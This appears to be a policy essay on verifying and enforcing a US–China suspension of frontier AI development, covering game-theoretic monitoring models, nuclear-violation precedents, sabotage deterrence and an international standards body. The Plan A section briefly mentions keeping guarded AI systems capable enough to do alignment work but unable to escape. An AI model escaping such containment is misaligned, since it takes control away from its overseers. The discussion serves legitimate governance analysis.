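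AI systems that do research could also accelerate the efficiency gains. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examines whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In his model, the share of research tasks that AI can do must grow fast enough that people don't hold up the rest. The amount of work AI gets out of each chip must also grow fast enough that the same computing power isn't spread too thinly across those tasks. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations.

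Tadepalli's result is not the probability of an acceleration during a suspension, because it leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models, which a suspension would restrict. The biggest source of uncertainty in his result is the rate of efficiency gains, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. But a treaty that allowed AI systems to work freely on better algorithms would depend on the restrictions on training to prevent an acceleration, and they might not be enough.

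### Free inquiry and the power to watch

A limit on research restricts what people may investigate, and perhaps what they may write, while a limit on chips restricts what equipment they may own and use. Scientists have good reason to resist limits on research, because nobody can reliably predict what a line of research will lead to. Scher acknowledges this difficulty when he discusses registering research plans in advance.

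People trying to make AI models safer often use the same methods as people trying to make them more capable. MIRI wants a halt to last until safety researchers have made much more progress. If officials interpreted the ban broadly, they could slow the work that would allow them to lift it.

The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which MIRI's draft cites. The act makes information about nuclear weapons design secret by default, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that it covers even private research that uses no government data.

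American courts are usually very reluctant to let the government stop a publication in advance, and they have never settled whether the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rule for nuclear weapons information is constitutional. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published much of the same information.

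The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government forbid publication of a patent application on national security grounds. In 1978 the government used the act against George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, but withdrew the secrecy order within months after protests.

These laws show that a democracy can restrict some scientific information for decades and remain a democracy. They are weaker precedents for a suspension, because they control who may know something while government laboratories continue the work. A suspension would have to stop those laboratories too. The Atomic Energy Act also limits what Americans may share with other countries, but a suspension would require letting Chinese inspectors learn enough about American research to check it. And a few specialists design nuclear weapons, while students and businesses everywhere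 use the methods of AI research.

The constitutional objection is stronger against a ban on papers than against a ban on large experiments. A government could require permission to train a model on thousands of chips and leave most discussion unregulated, but it would then have to accept that some useful ideas would reach people it did not trust.

Scher warns that governments could use his surveillance measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft agreement creates some risk of authoritarianism, though they think the present course creates more.

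The risk to freedom varies greatly between measures. Protecting whistleblowers poses little. Resident auditors in AI companies would resemble the federal inspectors who have worked at every American nuclear power station since 1978. But checking what models are working on could mean scanning every user's questions. A government that can search those conversations for AI research can also search them for dissent, just by changing what the software looks for. Warrants, independent courts and strict limits on what inspectors may keep would reduce the danger in a democracy, but would offer little protection in a country where the courts answer to the ruling party.

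### The hacker in the basement

Drexler's hacker could do some of this work today. He could buy eight H100s for about $250,000, and they would be enough to develop roughly half of the innovations in Barnett's study. He could also run and modify models that others have released. But a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take those chips about 5,000 years. He would need somebody else's data centre or a much better algorithm to build a frontier model.

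If efficiency tripled each year, then in about eight years he could match that run with a year's computing. The wait would be just under five years if efficiency rose sixfold annually, and about two if it rose 60-fold. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that progress on such small machines may be much slower, and the 60-fold rate depends partly on having larger models to learn from. For now, a government team with a hidden data centre is a more realistic threat than a lone hacker. Barnett worries that algorithms might eventually improve so much that a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. Inspectors would then have to search basements, and limits on chips would no longer help them.

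## Deterring and answering a violation

Detecting a violation helps only if it happens in time and somebody acts on it. The American strategist Fred Iklé made this point about nuclear arms control in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, *After Detection—What?* He argued that to be deterred from cheating, a government must fear what others will do once they find out, and he worried that democracies would do too little. Evidence of a violation is often ambiguous, voters do not want to pay for a new arms race, and politicians who championed the agreement are slow to admit that it has failed.

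### Four possible outcomes

Gan has tried to calculate when two rival countries would keep to a pause voluntarily. In his model, which he published as a preprint in November 2026, each country either pauses or secretly advances. This table gives the leader's payoff first, then the follower's:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

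The numbers come from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and sole control of the technology is worth another 4. If both countries pause or both advance, they share control equally, while a country that breaks out successfully gains sole control. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing reduces a country's total by 0.8 and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2.

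Without monitoring, both countries race. If its rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If its rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.0 when both could have had 2.5 by pausing.

Monitoring can change this. If the other side discovers a breakout in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheating side gets a payoff of 1.0, as in an open race, instead of 3.2.

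### How much monitoring is enough?

Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of times a month that it would uncover a secret advance. He counts the response window, *w*, from the day the cheating starts, so the discovery has to come within it. The chance of catching a cheat in time is then 1 − e^(−mw), and cheating does not pay if

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

- C is the payoff from cooperation, T from a successful breakout and R from a race.
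- ξ measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation.

Monitoring also has to be cheap enough for both countries to accept. If each pays η per unit, it will join only if cooperation still beats racing after it has paid:

m ≤ (C − R) / η

An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both conditions. In Gan's example, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383, and the window is 12 months at the start, so deterrence requires about 0.383/12, or 0.032, findings a month. That rate gives a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, which is just enough. A cheat gets 1.0 if caught in time and 3.2 otherwise, for an average of 2.5, the same as from cooperating. Gan sets η at 27, so both countries would accept up to 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. They can agree because this is more than the 0.032 required for deterrence.

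A 32 per cent chance of detection may deter a breakout, but 68 per cent of attempts would still succeed. Neither government would try if both calculate as Gan supposes, but one might if its leader overestimates his chances or wants control more than the model assumes. To cut the success rate to 10 per cent, the countries would need six times as much monitoring, which would cost each of them about 5.2, more than three times what each gains from cooperating. Even with the most monitoring they would be willing to pay for, about half of all breakouts would succeed.

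Gan says his values for survival and control are not based on evidence, and he calls the other payoffs illustrative too. He also assumes that every discovery is true and public. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, by contrast, some independent scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. The model is more useful for showing how the parts of an agreement depend on one another than for predicting how long an agreement would last.

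### Why time runs out

Both countries keep adding chips during Gan's pause, so the later a country starts cheating, the less time it needs. The table shows how quickly the window shrinks and what that does to the cost of deterrence:

| Months into the pause | Window in months | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
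| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Monitoring strong enough to deter a breakout would leave each country better off than racing until month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but each would do better by racing. By month 24, such monitoring would leave each country with a value of 0.70, compared with the 1.0 it could get by racing.

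Cheaper monitoring makes the agreement last longer, until month 31.8 if the cost halves. It also lasts longer if the follower does as much safety research as the leader during the pause. Cooperation is then safer and so more valuable, which makes breaking out less tempting and both countries willing to pay more for monitoring. Gan estimates that this shared research would extend the agreement to month 25.5, provided that checking it did not add too much to the cost.

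Faster growth in computing power shortens the agreement. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. A treaty that froze the number of chips would remove the cause of the shrinking window in this model, although better algorithms could still shrink it.

The timing also depends on how similar the rivals are. If the follower were six months behind, matched the leader's compute and copied nothing, deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the two countries would never agree at Gan's price.

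Finally, the threat to resume has to be believable. It is believable with the payoffs above. With the 80 per cent risk from Gan's simulation of a race, it is not believable at first, because the leader would rather stay paused, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The danger that gives both countries their best reason to pause also makes them reluctant to enforce the pause by racing. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. In this case, the agreement works only from then until month 10.4.

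### Plan A and its five-year pause

The best-known detailed plan for an American-Chinese agreement lasts much longer. The creators of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* call it "Plan A" because it is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race. Without their intervention, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. They let AI advance under a shared limit until it matches the best human experts in 2035, then pause until 2040. Larsen, one of the scenario's creators, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

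A five-year pause is more than three times as long as Gan's main example supports. Even if monitoring cost half as much, his figures suggest the window would become too short after roughly three years.

However, the two calculations assume different kinds of cheating. In Gan's model, the follower secretly uses its whole research programme, which keeps growing. Plan A would put nearly all chips in data centres that the other country's auditors could inspect. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, reports an estimate that the governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

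If that is right, a government would gain more by openly seizing its declared data centres than by hiding a few chips. The other side would notice at once, so monitoring would matter less than the speed and force of the response. Plan A's deterrent is that each country could destroy the other's computing capacity, though a country that did so should expect to lose its own in return.

*Introducing Plan A* also explains why the pause should not be longer. The agreement might collapse for unrelated reasons, as New START did. Russia suspended that treaty in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The plan is therefore to make quick progress on alignment by having millions of closely guarded AI systems work on it. These systems would have to be clever enough to solve the problem but not clever enough to escape, and nobody knows whether developers can keep them in that range for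 years.

A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A explains how each side could see and destroy the other's computers but has no real procedure for making decisions. This gap is serious because the two governments would have to keep raising a shared limit on capability. If American officials thought a model was safe and Chinese officials disagreed, threatening to destroy data centres would not help them work out who was right.

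### What happened to nuclear violators

In Gan's model, a country can respond to a violation only by resuming the forbidden work, which can be slow. When the Soviet Union restarted nuclear testing in September 1961, the United States exploded a device underground within two weeks but did not begin a new series of atmospheric tests until the following April. In 1963 the American military chiefs would support the test ban only if the United States stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly. In Gan's model, if a country needed one month to restart its AI programme, the agreement would end at month 14.8 instead of 18.9, and if it needed two months, the agreement would end at month 10.9.

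Other governments responded to North Korea with threats, then aid, and finally sanctions. In 1994 the United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon but feared a war that could devastate Seoul. That October it offered fuel oil and two power reactors, and North Korea froze its plutonium production under inspection. The freeze lasted about eight years and stopped construction of two larger reactors that could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. It collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

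The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. In 2016 and 2017 it tightened them until they covered most of the country's exports, but by 2025 North Korea had an estimated 50 warheads. MIRI cites North Korea as a good example of how the world can deal with a country that defies its rules. The sanctions made the bomb expensive, which may have discouraged other countries, but they did not stop North Korea. A suspension of superintelligence research would fail if even one country built superintelligence.

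Libya renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003, and American aircraft began removing the equipment within weeks. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had spent years under sanctions, mainly because of the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, and wanted to trade with the West again. His officials were already in secret talks with Britain and the United States in October 2003, when the two countries and their allies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

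President Bush's officials credited Libya's disarmament to the invasion of Iraq, while other analysts gave more weight to sanctions and to the assurance that Washington was not seeking to overthrow Gaddafi. Libya was also far from having a bomb, so it had little to surrender. In 2011, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. North Korea's government said at the time that he had been tricked into disarming.

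Iran is the longest case and includes almost every kind of response. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Natanz spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them within months. Assassins also killed several Iranian nuclear scientists.

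Under the nuclear agreement of 2015, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and shipped out most of its enriched uranium. By American estimates, this lengthened the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the agreed limits. Iran began to exceed them the next year and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by 2021.

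The threat of punishment deters a government from cheating only if the government also expects others to leave it alone when it complies, as Libya and Iran show. Chinese negotiators will know that a new American president can reverse a predecessor's promise.

### Does bombing work?

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it had started operating. Supporters of the raid point out that Iraq never made plutonium there and had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had not yet firmly committed to building a weapon, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start the much larger secret programme that inspectors found after the Gulf War. The raid may therefore have sped up Iraq's work on another route to a bomb, even though it delayed the plutonium route.

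Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in September 2007 is a better example of success. Syria had built the reactor in secret with North Korean help and did not rebuild it. Its programme depended on one building and on foreign expertise, whereas Iraq had thousands of its own specialists.

In June 2025, American and Israeli strikes hit known enrichment plants in Iran. The Pentagon estimated the following month that they had set the programme back by one to two years. But the strikes also ended most inspections, which left other governments less sure where the uranium was. That September, the UN sanctions that had been lifted under the 2015 nuclear agreement came back into force.

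These examples are a poor guide to a suspension whose main parties are the United States and China. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack, but the United States and China both have them. A data centre is as easy to bomb as an enrichment plant, but bombing it would not destroy copies of a model that its owner had stored elsewhere.

Sanctions would work too slowly to stop a training run. A government that already had the chips could complete a frontier-sized run in about 100 days, and no country on record has given up a nuclear programme that quickly because of sanctions. Export controls would not take away chips the government already owned, so they would do more good before a violation, by limiting how many chips a future violator had when it began.

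### Sabotage as a deterrent

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed making sabotage the main deterrent. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and Schmidt used to run Google. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country aggressively sought to dominate AI alone, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start by secretly spoiling training runs, then attack a data centre's computers or power supply, and bomb the data centre as a last resort.

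The three argue that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, so the great powers are already in this position whether or not they admit it. Each government need only believe that a rival could wreck its project, so no treaty or mutual trust is necessary.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one important respect. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, but someone sabotaging an AI project has to act before the feared system exists, and may have only partial intelligence about what a data centre is doing. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised the proposal soon after it appeared, partly because a policy of preventive attack could itself cause a war.

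David Abecassis, who helped write the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, thought the proposal needed clearer and earlier red lines. The most dangerous step, in which AI systems improve their successors with little human help, is hard to see from outside and may leave little time to respond. After Amodei said in September that AI was helping to build its successors, no government declared that anyone had crossed a red line.

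The threat of sabotage also gives developers a reason to hide their work underground, as Iran did, or spread it across more sites. Doing so would undo one of the main advantages that inspectors of AI have over inspectors of biological weapons.

Defenders of sabotage can reply that a saboteur does not need certainty. Gan's example supports them to some extent, since a 32 per cent chance of losing the prize is enough to deter a government with those payoffs. Sabotage also does not force the responding country to join a dangerous race, so threatening it may be believable when threatening to resume development is not. But the threat works better alongside a treaty than in place of one, because a treaty gives both sides a common definition of a violation and inspectors who can show that one has occurred. This makes them less likely to attack a legitimate project by mistake.

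### Countries that never join

A country that has not signed an agreement does not violate it by continuing its research. MIRI accepts that one careless project outside the coalition could cancel out everyone else's restraint. Non-members could also host secret research for members, hire their scientists and undercut their companies. Members would have to pay to monitor them, with few members sharing the cost in the early years.

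MIRI proposes dealing with countries outside the coalition mainly by denying them chips. If the coalition included the United States, China and the countries that supply chipmaking equipment, an outsider could hardly build modern AI chips by itself, and the chips it already had would gradually wear out. The coalition would also refuse to import AI services from non-members. Countries that joined could use the coalition's supervised computing centres, and poorer members would get help with the cost of inspections.

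The draft would require members to forbid their citizens to fund, teach or work on banned projects anywhere, so a researcher who moved to a non-member country could face arrest. This may discourage a well-known scientist with a family at home, but it would have less effect on people the non-member country had trained itself.

If sanctions failed, the coalition could turn to cyberattacks and then seize or disable the chips. It would do this to any country that was credibly moving towards superintelligence, including one that had never joined or had left after giving twelve months' notice. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The coalition would therefore have to either argue that any superintelligence project amounted to an attack or persuade all five permanent members not to use their vetoes.

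MIRI hopes for membership at least as wide as that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that would not be wide enough. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined that treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. Governments also find it hard to keep punishing a useful country for decades. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their nuclear tests in 1998, then lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted help against al-Qaeda and the Taliban. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to sell India civilian nuclear technology, although it still had not joined the treaty.

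The chip supply gives an AI coalition more leverage than the nuclear suppliers had, at least over small and medium-sized countries. That leverage would be of little use against China, which is building its own supply chain. MIRI considers it vital to bring in every country with very large numbers of advanced chips, so its plan for non-members depends on first persuading China, the most difficult of them.

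### A standards body

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford initiative behind the 2025 verification report, sees little hope that the United States and China will soon agree on a binding treaty about the pace of AI. In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026, he proposed a less ambitious step, creating an international body to set safety standards and certify countries that enforced them (Trager 2026). He thinks governments could establish it within months by a declaration at a summit.

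His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 countries created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has since grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards. The FATF assesses whether governments regulate their banks properly, but does not inspect the banks itself. It puts governments that fall short on grey and black lists. Banks elsewhere must treat blacklisted countries with extra suspicion and often stop doing business with them, because a mistake could lead to billions in fines or the loss of access to dollar payments.

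The AI body would work similarly. Its standards could forbid models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure. They could require outside safety evaluations, and allow AI to build its own successors only under strict supervision and only if people could stop it. Members would trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards. The Netherlands could refuse to ship lithography machines to countries that did not, and South Korea could refuse to sell them memory chips. Companies that supply computing power would provide data to help the body check compliance.

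Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) suggested certifying whole countries, on the condition that they restrict trade with uncertified ones. That would give a government a reason to join even if it cared little about AI risk, since its companies could otherwise lose both suppliers and customers.

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, also prefers finance to nuclear weapons as a model. In Fortune (2026), she pointed out that governments ran nuclear weapons programmes at identifiable sites, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. In a later article, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), she argued for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust. Each country would still need enough confidence that the other was also holding back.

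FATF's record shows the weakness of checking laws. In 2022 it reported that 76 per cent of countries had adequate rules on paper, but that many struggled to apply them. Trager notes that anyone can read American law to learn whether companies must report AI incidents. Reading the law would not show whether a company had hidden an incident, or whether a government had exempted its own secret laboratory.

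Large countries are also harder to blacklist. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but by 2025 it had not put Russia on either of its lists, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. An AI body would face the same difficulty with the United States or China, and either country could retaliate against smaller members that refused to trade with it. Trager expects both to join, particularly if their trading partners do.

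A standards body could not enforce a suspension against a great power that wanted to break it, but it could keep some companies from escaping the rules by moving abroad. It could also revise those rules quickly, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) did within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. American and Chinese officials would also get practice in agreeing on which research is dangerous, which they would need before they could agree on what counts as a violation.
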